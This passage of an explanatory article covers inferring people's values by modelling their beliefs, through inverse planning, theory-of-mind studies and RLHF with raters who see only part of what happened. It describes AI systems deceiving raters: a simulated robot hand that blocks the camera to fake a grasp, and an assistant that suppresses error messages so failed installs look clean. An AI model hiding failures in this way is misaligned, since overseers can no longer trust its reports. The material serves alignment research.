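# Inferring a person's values by modelling how they form beliefs

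## Why does inferring someone's values require a model of their beliefs?

Value inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, say or approve of. Economists do it when they estimate demand from purchases, websites when they pick the next post to show, and AI developers when they train a system on people's judgements of its answers. People act on their beliefs as well as their wants, and those beliefs are often incomplete or false. One family of methods therefore first models how a person forms beliefs, and only then infers their values.

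Suppose a man is choosing where to have lunch. He values a meal at café A at 10, a meal at café B at 6 and a wasted walk at 0. He knows that B is open, but he thinks there is only a 50% chance that A is. Walking to A is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and walking to B is worth 6, so he walks to B. In fact, A is open. An observer who knows this, and assumes the man knows it too, concludes that he prefers B. He actually prefers A, so if she uses her conclusion to book his lunch tomorrow, she will book the wrong café.

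The man made no mistake in his reasoning. He would have gone to A if he had thought it was more than 60% likely to be open, since 0.6 × 10 = 6. The observer can safely conclude from the walk only that the man's probability that A was open, multiplied by his value for A, was less than his value for B. If he values B at 6, he could value A at 10 and think it 50% likely to be open, or value A at 7 and think it 80% likely. He could also value A at 4 and be certain it is open, which is the only one of these cases where he prefers B.

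Any choice depends on three unknowns: what the person believes, what they value, and the rule they use to combine the two. The man's rule was to take the option with the higher expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability). Someone else might go wherever they went last time, or follow the man's rule but sometimes make mistakes. An observer who knows two of the three unknowns can learn something about the third from the choice, but she usually knows none of them and has to make assumptions.

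*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) represents each of the three separately in a computer model and works through a case much like the café. Someone takes a long route to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is shut. The route is evidence that he wanted noodles most if he believed the shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles either way if he knew it was shut. Some people asked to explain the walk suggested the false belief unprompted, so the inference is familiar from everyday life. A program that treats every departure from the best route as random error cannot make this inference.

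Economists have long had the same problem. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, pointed out that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly get round this by assuming that people have particular expectations. He thought it better to ask people what probabilities they assign to outcomes. Koşar and O'Dea, reviewing later work, report that researchers have almost always estimated their models of decision-making from choices alone, though a growing literature adds data on people's expectations.

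### One belief and the process behind it

The observer could avoid her mistake by asking the man how likely he thinks A is to be open, but his answer would not help her much tomorrow, when he may believe something else.

Suppose the man knows that A's lights are on 90% of the time when it is open and 20% of the time when it is shut. Tomorrow he again starts with a 50% probability that A is open, but he passes the window and sees the lights on. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, his new probability is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.82. Café A is now worth 8.2 to him, so he goes there. A second man with the same values and the same 50% never looks at windows, so he stays at 50% and goes to B. On the first day, nobody could have told the two men apart by their beliefs, values or choices.

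They differ in the process that forms their beliefs. Here, a *belief model* is an explicit account of how a person gets from what they observe to what they believe. An observer needs such a model to predict or interpret the person's judgements in new situations, because a list of their current beliefs doesn't show what they will believe after seeing something new. Such situations are common in AI training, where the system's behaviour keeps changing and people have to judge things they have never seen before.

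*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) represents belief formation as a function that takes any observation a person might receive and returns how strongly the person believes each of a set of features is present. The features are high-level properties of what happened, such as whether a proof is correct. A person can see everything and still misjudge these features. For example, someone who reads every line of a proof may not know enough mathematics to tell whether it works. So better access to the facts doesn't by itself remove the need for a belief model.

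### States, rewards and two ways of learning them

Research on this problem mostly uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a high numerical score. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, such as where the man is standing and which cafés are open. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as his walk from the office to B and the meal that follows. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, such as "Go to A if the lights are on, otherwise to B." A policy can also be partly random.

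A *reward function* scores single states or steps by how much the person values them. A *return function* scores whole trajectories, in the simplest case by adding up the rewards, often with a discount on later ones. But someone who wants a varied week of lunches values Friday's meal partly by how it differs from the previous four, which a fixed score for each meal can't capture. Lang and Forré start from return functions, which can represent such values. The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

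*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), who set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the behaviour was optimal and still found that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits every policy. The method also needs an assumption about how a person's reward function leads to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that in practice this assumption will be wrong to some degree, which researchers call misspecification. The observer at the café had a misspecified model of the man because she assumed that he knew what she knew.

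*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains an AI system on a reward function learned from the judgements of people, called *raters*, about its behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of one-to-two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers, trained a policy to score well on it, and then asked raters to compare clips of the new behaviour. Companies have since used RLHF on language models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with raters comparing written answers instead of clips.

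### What noisy choices reveal

Raters do not pick the better option every time, and neither do people at lunch. The usual way to allow for this is to treat the person as *Boltzmann-rational*: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's scaled value. For two options with returns G₁ and G₂, the probability of choosing the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\beta G_1}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (G_1 - G_2)}}$$

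β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose either option with equal probability, and as β grows, the probability that they pick the better one approaches 1. When the person is unsure of the facts, expected returns replace G₁ and G₂. For the man at lunch these are 5 and 6, so with β = 1 he goes to A with probability 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%. If he had known that A was open, the returns would have been 10 and 6 and the probability about 98%.

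The formula is still in everyday use. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to people's demonstrations of a task. But it is only an approximation. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make occasional errors however much better one clip is than the other. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, raises a more troubling problem. Raters may split evenly between two answers because they failed to notice a large difference, for instance when one answer is fluent but subtly misleading. The formula would still imply that the answers are about equally good, so a system that relies on it would conclude that the raters are indifferent, again mistaking a gap in their knowledge for a value.

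A return function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to differences that do not matter. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates the basic result for raters who see everything. If the formula did hold and β were known, each choice probability would correspond to exactly one difference in returns, so enough comparisons would give the difference between every pair of trajectories. Those differences would determine the whole return function except for a constant added to every return.

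The constant doesn't change which choice is best. If we add 100 to every outcome in the café example, A is worth 110, B is worth 106 and a wasted walk is worth 100. Walking to A now has an expected value of 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 100 = 105, against 106 for B. The gap is still 1, so the man behaves as before. The best policy for an AI system trained on the result also stays the same, because every policy's expected return rises by 100. However, the constant has to be added once to every whole trajectory, including wasted walks. A bonus for each step could make a long detour look better than a short walk.

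The guarantee holds only if the observer is right about what the person believes. The observer who assumes that the man knows A is open sees him go there about 270 times in a thousand lunches. She puts 27% into the formula and infers that B is worth 1 more to him than A. In fact A is worth 4 more, and watching another thousand lunches would only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

### The robot hand

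OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (Amodei, Christiano and Ray, 2017) describes an early instance in machine learning, from joint work with DeepMind on RLHF. The researchers wanted a simulated robot to grasp objects, and raters judged its attempts from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, and raters approved because it appeared to be grasping the object when it wasn't.

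The raters' values were fine. They wanted the robot to grasp the object, and they believed that it had. The error arose because the training process credited their approval to what the robot had actually done, which was to hold its hand in front of the object. Lang and Forré use this case to explain their alternative. If the developers had known what the raters believed, they could have credited the approval to grasping, and the same feedback would have taught the robot to grasp the object.

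OpenAI solved the problem more simply, by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth. This fix works well when someone has noticed the illusion and knows how to correct it, but it helps less when raters cannot follow a system's work even with a clear view. The case is also a single anecdote, with no count of how many raters were fooled or how often.

Some experimental evidence suggests that beliefs affect raters' judgements. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group of people a video of a self-driving car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. The people who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving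 (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with 46 people in each group, and neither group differed reliably from a third that had watched no video. Dandekar and colleagues attribute the shift to beliefs about what the car could do, and the participants' written comments on the car's skills support this explanation. But watching a crash might also make people care more about safety, in which case part of the shift was in their values.

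The proposal is to model how a person gets from what they observe to what they believe, and then to interpret their choices and judgements as responses to the situation they believed they were in. It faces two serious doubts. The first is whether the belief model can be accurate enough. Lang and Forré concede that nobody can model a person's beliefs precisely, or even list all the features the person thinks in terms of, and someone using a wrong belief model can misread values just as the observer at the café did. The second is whether beliefs and values can be separated. The same walk to B fitted several pairs of beliefs and values, and further evidence may never single out one pair. It may also be that beliefs and values shape each other, or that there is no single correct way to divide a mind into the two.

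## How can beliefs and desires be inferred together from actions?

The man's walk to café B fits several pairs of beliefs and values, but it is much more likely under some pairs than others. *Inverse planning* uses this difference. The observer first lists candidate pairs of beliefs and desires ("desire" is the usual word for a value in this part of psychology). For each pair, she works out how likely someone with that belief and desire would be to do what she saw. She weights each pair by that likelihood and by how plausible she found the pair beforehand, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

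If b is a belief, d a desire and a the observed action, Bayes' rule for the pair is

$$P(b,d \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid b,d)\,P(b,d)}{\sum_{b',d'} P(a \mid b',d')\,P(b',d')}$$

P(b, d) is the *prior*, the probability she gave the pair before she saw anything. P(a | b, d) is the *likelihood* of the action, usually given by the Boltzmann formula. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, her probability for the pair after she sees the action.

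Suppose she considers only two beliefs the man might hold, that A is 50% likely to be open or that A is 90% likely to be open. She also considers two desires he might have, either preferring A with the same values as before (10 for A and 6 for B) or preferring B with those values swapped. The rest of the example is unchanged, with β = 1, and she gives each of the four belief-desire pairs a prior of 25%. Then she sees him walk to B.

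| His probability that A is open | His preference | Prior | Likelihood of walking to B | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.183 | 0.26 |
| 90% | A | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 50% | B | 0.25 | 0.999 | 0.250 | 0.36 |
| 90% | B | 0.25 | 0.990 | 0.248 | 0.36 |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, which is about 0.69. She now thinks there is a 72% chance that he prefers B. If she had assumed he knew A was open, she would have been 98% sure after seeing the same walk.

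Her conclusions about his belief and his desire now depend on each other. If he prefers A, there is a 94% chance that he was the doubtful man, because a confident man who preferred A would almost certainly have gone there. If he prefers B, she can learn almost nothing from the walk about what he believed.

The next day he sees that A's lights are on, and he goes to A. The observer now needs her belief model to work out that seeing the lights raises his confidence from 50% to 82%, as before, or from 90% to 98%, depending on where he started. She multiplies each old weight by the new likelihood and ends up 97% sure that he prefers A, and 91% sure that he prefers A and started out doubtful. Two lunches were enough because she had only four pairs to choose from and knew how he interprets the lights. Her prior also mattered. If she had begun 80% sure that he preferred A, she would still have been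 61% sure of it after the first day.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) uses the same step-by-step multiplication for longer sequences. A program lists every combination of goal and starting situation, then multiplies each combination's weight by the likelihood of each new action. However, the program assumes that the person knows their surroundings perfectly and only the observer can be ignorant, so it could not explain the man's walk to B by his doubts.

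### The food trucks

Psychologists developed inverse planning to explain how people attribute beliefs and desires to one another, an ability called *theory of mind*. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) proposed the framework, and *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) applied it to beliefs and desires together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) then tested it in detail against human observers' judgements.

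In an experiment, 16 participants watched a triangle, which stood for a hungry student, move around a simple map. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. In one scenario, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot when he leaves his office, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Although the Mexican truck never appeared on the screen, participants judged that he wanted Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and that he had wrongly expected to find the Mexican truck.

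The researchers' model makes this inference by Bayes' rule. For a single step, in which the student looks, revises his belief and acts, it is

$$P(b_0,b_1,d,o,s \mid a) \propto P(a \mid b_1,d)\;P(b_1 \mid o,b_0)\;P(o \mid s)\;P(b_0,d,s)$$

The last factor is the prior over the situation s, the student's first belief b₀ and his desires d. P(o | s) gives what he sees, which in the model is everything in his line of sight. P(b₁ | o, b₀) gives his new belief, which he forms by Bayes' rule, and P(a | b₁, d) gives his action. P(o | s) and P(b₁ | o, b₀) make up the belief model.

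The researchers gave the model the map and the parking rules. They assumed that the student is Boltzmann-rational, that each step costs him a little effort, and that his desires stay the same during the walk. They gave all the candidate beliefs and desires roughly equal prior probabilities, and fitted β to the participants' ratings, which gave a value of 2.5.

Over 73 scenarios, the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings of desires and 0.78 with their ratings of beliefs. Ratings of beliefs were harder to predict because they changed with small details of the map that hardly affected ratings of desires. But the high correlation for desires came mostly from differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or turning back from the far one. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual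 scenarios had almost no correlation with people's ratings of desires (0.07).

They also tried simpler models. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were. Its correlation with people's ratings was about zero for beliefs, as expected, but it also fell for desires, to 0.72. So ignoring beliefs made the estimates of desires worse, as it did at the café. Another model used only statistical links between the student's movements and people's ratings, without representing mental states. It did poorly on desires (0.62) but matched the full model on beliefs (0.77), although its predictions fell mostly into two clusters.

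In a second experiment, participants knew the student's preferences and had to work out from his route where three food carts were, without seeing them. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement-based model. This is stronger support for the full model because the researchers had not designed it for that task.

The triangle had no beliefs or desires, so the researchers could only compare the model's attributions with people's, and these numbers don show whether either were true. If a real student had walked round the building to look for a friend, the model and the participants would have agreed with each other and both been wrong. The researchers also left out five scenarios that did not fit their assumption of a rational agent, which real people sometimes violate too.

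### False beliefs and temptation

People can also act against their own preferences while knowing all the facts. Evans and colleagues allowed for false beliefs and also modelled this behaviour with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the person's impatience. With k = 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so they plan to wait for the larger sum, then take the $100 when day 30 comes.

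Economists call someone who does not foresee this change of mind *naive* and someone who does *sophisticated*. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. If she is naive, she must value the café more than donuts, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when she passed them. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

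The program is given the map, which places are open and the route the person took. It has to infer how much the person values each place, what they believe about which places are open, how impatient and how error-prone they are, and whether they are naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all. Each unknown has a uniform prior over a limited range. The program then tries combinations on a grid and weighs them as the observer weighed her four pairs.

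Evans and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 participants had seen the person in the story choose the vegetarian café twice before, and knew that this person had all the facts. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

In the second, people knew nothing about the person's preferences or knowledge and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the short route and 40 for the long one, which the researchers sorted into categories. The three explanations the program rated most likely were also the three that people gave most often, and both the program and people ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. The program did so because temptation explains these routes only if the values of the two places fall within a narrow range.

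The third experiment showed 50 people someone who chose donuts twice and the vegetarian café once, taking the long way round to reach the café. The program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, while a version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts. Of the participants, 54% said the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The result shows that people did not simply count choices, but because the margin includes an even split, it does not show that most of them agreed with the program. As with the food trucks, the program was judged against other people's opinions. Evans and colleagues list finding a different standard among their priorities for further work.

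### What a player thinks the controls do

A person can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. Someone who presses a button that she thinks moves a cursor left, when it really moves it down, looks as though she wants to go down. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer this kind of mistaken picture. They assume that a person's actions are nearly the best ones available if the world works as the person thinks it does. The value of taking action a in state s is then

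$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

T is the person's belief about which state s′ will follow, R is their reward function, V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, and γ discounts the future. The person chooses actions Boltzmann-rationally according to their values Q. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses the real behaviour of the world for T and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues start with tasks where they know R, because they set the goal themselves, and solve for T. They then use that T to infer what the person wants in new tasks.

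A single training task is not enough to infer what a person believes about the controls. If the goal is always the top corner, a belief that every button leads there would explain anything the person presses. With several goals, the same beliefs about the controls have to explain behaviour aimed at different places. The researchers also tried requiring that any result the person expects from a button be one that some button could really produce. This helped in some simulations but not in others.

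In one simulation, artificial users moved around a 7 × 7 grid with their buttons scrambled. The method recovered what the users believed the buttons did. It was more accurate with more training tasks, and recovering the beliefs was much easier when the scrambling was the same everywhere. In another simulation, the method recovered a user's belief that objects have no inertia.

The researchers then tested value inference on the scrambled-button users. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that users understood the buttons, learned the wrong reward functions. The same algorithm learned accurate ones when given the recovered model of what users believed the buttons did. A third algorithm estimated beliefs and rewards together, without the tasks whose goals were known. It did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, so knowing the users' goals in some tasks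 made a large difference.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and played as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions made more sense under a slower version of the game's physics, so the researchers built an assistant that worked out where the player expected to go next and moved the craft there. With its help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement that their intended actions had been carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

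This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it was right about the players' beliefs. The assistant also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study did not compare it with simply slowing the craft. Reddy and colleagues point out that a player might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to use. All the players had the same goal, to land safely, so the study did not test whether the method can discover what real people want.

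### Language models that supply the hypotheses

In all these studies, researchers wrote the hypotheses by hand, knowing that there were three trucks, or seven physical settings to vary. Nobody can list everything a person might believe or want in ordinary life, so researchers have turned to language models.

In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), participants watched a character search a maze for keys hidden in boxes, then rated sentences about what the character believed. A language model only translated the sentences into a formal language, and inverse planning estimated how likely they were to be true. These estimates correlated highly with people's ratings, including for sentences about uncertainty and false beliefs. GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, which judged the sentences directly, matched people's ratings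 less closely.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for much more of the inference. Given a story and a question about someone's mental state, the language model picks out what happened, suggests a few possible beliefs or goals, and estimates each probability that Bayes' rule needs. The program starts with only the latest event and as few mental variables as it can. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or an earlier event and tries again.

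In one of their examples, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. Unknown to her, a monkey damages them, and she then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The program's first model contains the roses, what she saw and what she believes, and gives a 50% probability that she believes the roses are fresh. The program then adds her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet is unlikely to start arranging roses that she thinks are damaged, so Kavya's action is evidence that she believes they are fresh.

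On five sets of test questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9% correct, against 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it used. The gap was largest on *MMToM-QA* (2024), which tests inferring a goal given a belief or a belief given a goal. AutoToM scored 75.5% there and GPT-4o 44.0%. When researchers chose the variables by hand, the average was 82.7%, so automating that choice reduced accuracy only slightly. Much stronger language models have since replaced GPT-4o, and AutoToM's advantage over them may be smaller. Unlike the food-truck ratings, the tests have correct answers, but they concern characters in artificial situations.

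Zhang and colleagues report that AutoToM sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses, misjudges probabilities when several hypotheses are similar, or leaves out a mental variable that matters. Leaving out a variable is a particular danger when inferring what someone values. AutoToM scores a model by how certain its answer is, minus a small penalty for each mental variable. In the lunch example, a model that ignores the man's beliefs is 98% sure that he prefers B, and a model that includes them is 72% sure. The first model scores better because it is more certain and has fewer variables, but it makes the same mistake as the original observer. AutoToM would avoid this mistake only if the language model included the man's beliefs from the start.

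*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot and a person who see the thing they are building from different sides. A language model predicts what the person would do for each target they might have in mind, and a second step compares these predictions with what the person did. This is inverse planning with a language model in place of an explicit formula for how people choose actions.

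*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) instead represents hypotheses about people as short programs. In its example, Zoe meets Ali at a bar and infers from that where Ali probably works. The next day she uses this to guess which bar Ali will choose. To predict Zoe's choice, an observer has to model Zoe's inference about Ali, which a single standard network of probabilities cannot represent.

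According to *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), recent systems in which several language models track one another's beliefs and goals have been used only in game-like or synthetic settings. They still need to be tested outside the laboratory. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) criticizes work on inferring people's intentions because that work resolves ambiguity using only the actions and instructions already available. In the café example, the observer could not get past 72% on the first day by calculating better. She needed to see another lunch or ask the man a question.

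### Inferring values from other values

People care about many things that never show in their behaviour. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the *value generalization problem*. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to run away from one. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, does too. He argues that we can make such predictions because people value many things for their effects, so an observer who knows someone's basic values and beliefs can work out other values that the person has never acted on.

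His main example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she does not want flu. He gives a formula for the value of an outcome o that affects other outcomes x₁ to xₙ:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o)\big]$$

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the probabilities are the person's own estimates. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She thinks her risk is 20% without the vaccine and 8% with it. The expected value is −8 with the vaccine and −20 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 12 to her, even if she does not value being vaccinated for its own sake.

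De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would miss this. If a program saw Miriam get the vaccine, it might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It could not infer that she wants to avoid flu, and it would have no reason to think she had lost interest in the vaccine if the vaccine stopped working.

The argument is convincing, but only when the observer already knows both the person's basic values and their beliefs. A neighbour who dislikes flu just as much, but thinks the vaccine raises her risk to 30%, values being vaccinated at −10. So inferring one value from another depends on a belief model as much as inferring a value from an action does.

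Working in the other direction, from vaccination to the reason for it, is harder. De Font-Reaulx says that someone who sees Miriam get the vaccine can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. But Miriam might get it to protect her father, or because her employer requires it. Each reason would lead to different choices elsewhere, and the observer again has to weigh possible explanations, as she did at the café.

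The scorpion is also an easy case, because nearly everyone has similar beliefs about scorpions and similar feelings about being stung. People may have no settled beliefs about a new technology, and may come to disagree about its effects. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for something as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so the observer has to predict what they would come to believe. His argument is stronger for large catastrophes, which would damage almost everything people care about, so the observer can be wrong about many details and still get the answer right.

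The formula's sum must also avoid counting the same outcome twice. Suppose Miriam wants to avoid flu partly because it would keep her off work. If the sum includes both flu and missing work as effects of the vaccine, it counts missing work twice. De Font-Reaulx does not test the formula or the wider proposal in an experiment. He cites many neuroscience studies that explain motivation by calculations of expected value. These support his claim that people derive some values from others, but they do not show that an observer can recover the connections.

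De Font-Reaulx's approach helps to distinguish two people who behave alike. He imagines a smoker who falsely believes that smoking hardly affects his health and who would quit if he knew otherwise. Evans and colleagues mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who can recalculate the first smoker's values using accurate beliefs will predict that he would quit. The second smoker already has accurate beliefs and needs a different kind of help. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI system should serve what the first smoker wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts.

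### What each method fixes in advance

All these methods need a list of hypotheses, a prior over them and a rule for how beliefs and desires lead to actions. The final step rescales the weights to add up to 1, even if the true explanation isn't on the list. If the man at lunch went to B to meet a friend, the observer would still divide all of the probability among her four pairs, and she couldn't tell from the result that the true explanation was missing.

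| Method | Hypotheses | Priors | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, food trucks | A grid of values for the three trucks and a grid of first beliefs about the parking spots | Roughly uniform | Boltzmann-rational planning, with a small cost for each step |
| Evans and colleagues | Limited ranges of values, beliefs, impatience and error; the person is naive, sophisticated or not impatient | Uniform and independent | Boltzmann-rational planning, with or without hyperbolic discounting |
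| Reddy and colleagues, Lunar Lander | 100 random settings of the game's physics, with the reward function already known | None beyond the choice of settings | Boltzmann-rational planning under the physics the player believes in |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoToM | A few beliefs, goals and observations that a language model suggests | The language model's estimates | The language model's estimate of how likely an action is, given a belief and a goal |
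| De Font-Reaulx | A network of outcomes and the effects the person expects them to have | Left open | Expected value, by the person's own probabilities |

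## What does a model of the rater's beliefs change in learning from feedback?

Inverse planning infers values from what people do, while RLHF learns from people's judgements of an AI system's behaviour. Raters often see only part of that behaviour. For example, someone who gives ChatGPT's answer a thumbs-up may never have seen the web pages it used. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF learns from such judgements and how modelling the rater's beliefs would change the result.

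In their model, each trajectory τ gives the rater an observation o, such as a log file. Several trajectories may produce the same log, so the rater has to guess what happened. B(τ | o) is the probability they give to trajectory τ after seeing o, and G(τ) is the return of that trajectory. The rater values the observation at its expected return:

$$(B \cdot G)(o) = \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\,G(\tau)$$

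B is a table with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory, and G is a list of returns. Multiplying them gives one expected return for each observation. The man at lunch made the same calculation when he valued the walk to café A at 5.

A rater who compares two observations then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with expected returns in place of actual ones:

$$P(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[(B \cdot G)(o_1) - (B \cdot G)(o_2)\right]}}$$

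B is a belief model because it covers every observation the rater could receive, but the beliefs it describes don't have to be sensible. B can describe a rater who thinks every clean log means success or one who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule.

### What ordinary RLHF learns

Ordinary RLHF leaves B out and assumes that raters saw the whole of each trajectory. It looks for a return function whose differences explain the raters' choices. But those choices depend on differences in B · G, so with unlimited comparisons it arrives at

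$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = (B \cdot G)(O(\tau))$$

plus a constant. O(τ) is what the rater sees of trajectory τ, and the derivation assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same. G_obs(τ) is therefore how good the trajectory looks to the rater, and a system trained on it learns to look good. The same problem affects direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function.

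Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI assistant that installs software while the rater reads the log. The assistant first installs drivers for a graphics card, then can try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. It can also add a command that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. The rater would rather see an error than have the assistant hide it, so a hidden failure is worth 1 less than a visible one.

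Suppose that when the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant stopped there and a 50% chance that it hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so the rater's expected value for this log is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What the assistant did | What the log shows | True return | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
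| Stopped after the drivers | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |
| Tried CUDA openly and succeeded | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Tried CUDA openly and failed | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| Tried CUDA with errors hidden and succeeded | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| Tried CUDA with errors hidden and failed | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, trying it openly is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. Hiding the errors is worth 3, but to the rater it appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the assistant to hide errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and gives feedback as accurately as the log allows.

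A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If q is the rater's probability that a log with only the drivers hides a failure, the rater values a hidden failure at 1 − 6q and an open one at −4. Hiding a failure therefore lowers the rater's estimate once q is above 5/6, or about 83%.

But suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time and the rater's suspicion is 90%. The assistant should now stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. However, the rater values stopping at −4.4, because the rater suspects that the log hides a failure. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an open attempt avoids the rater's suspicion.

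A rater who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly would judge correctly on average. In the first case, a rater who knew that the assistant always tries CUDA and always hides errors would be certain that a log showing only the drivers meant a failure. The rater would then value hiding errors at 3, its true value. Lang and colleagues prove the general result, but they call its assumptions unrealistic. Training keeps changing the assistant's behaviour, so the rater would have to keep updating their beliefs.

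Raters also can't always solve the problem by answering differently. Suppose a careful repair and a quick patch look identical, and the careful repair is better, but attempting it occasionally ends in a visible failure. If raters score the shared appearance above the failure, the system will always choose the patch, because the patch never visibly fails. If they score it below, the system will fail on purpose, so no set of answers leads it to attempt the careful repair. This is a version of an example in Lang and colleagues' appendix, and it applies to any RLHF that treats raters' answers as if the raters had seen everything.

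### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The two failures in the CUDA example have names. For any trajectory, the *overestimation error* is how much better it looks than it is, and the *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks than it is:

$$E^{+}(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\big)$$

$$E^{-}(\tau) = \max\big(0,\; G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)\big)$$

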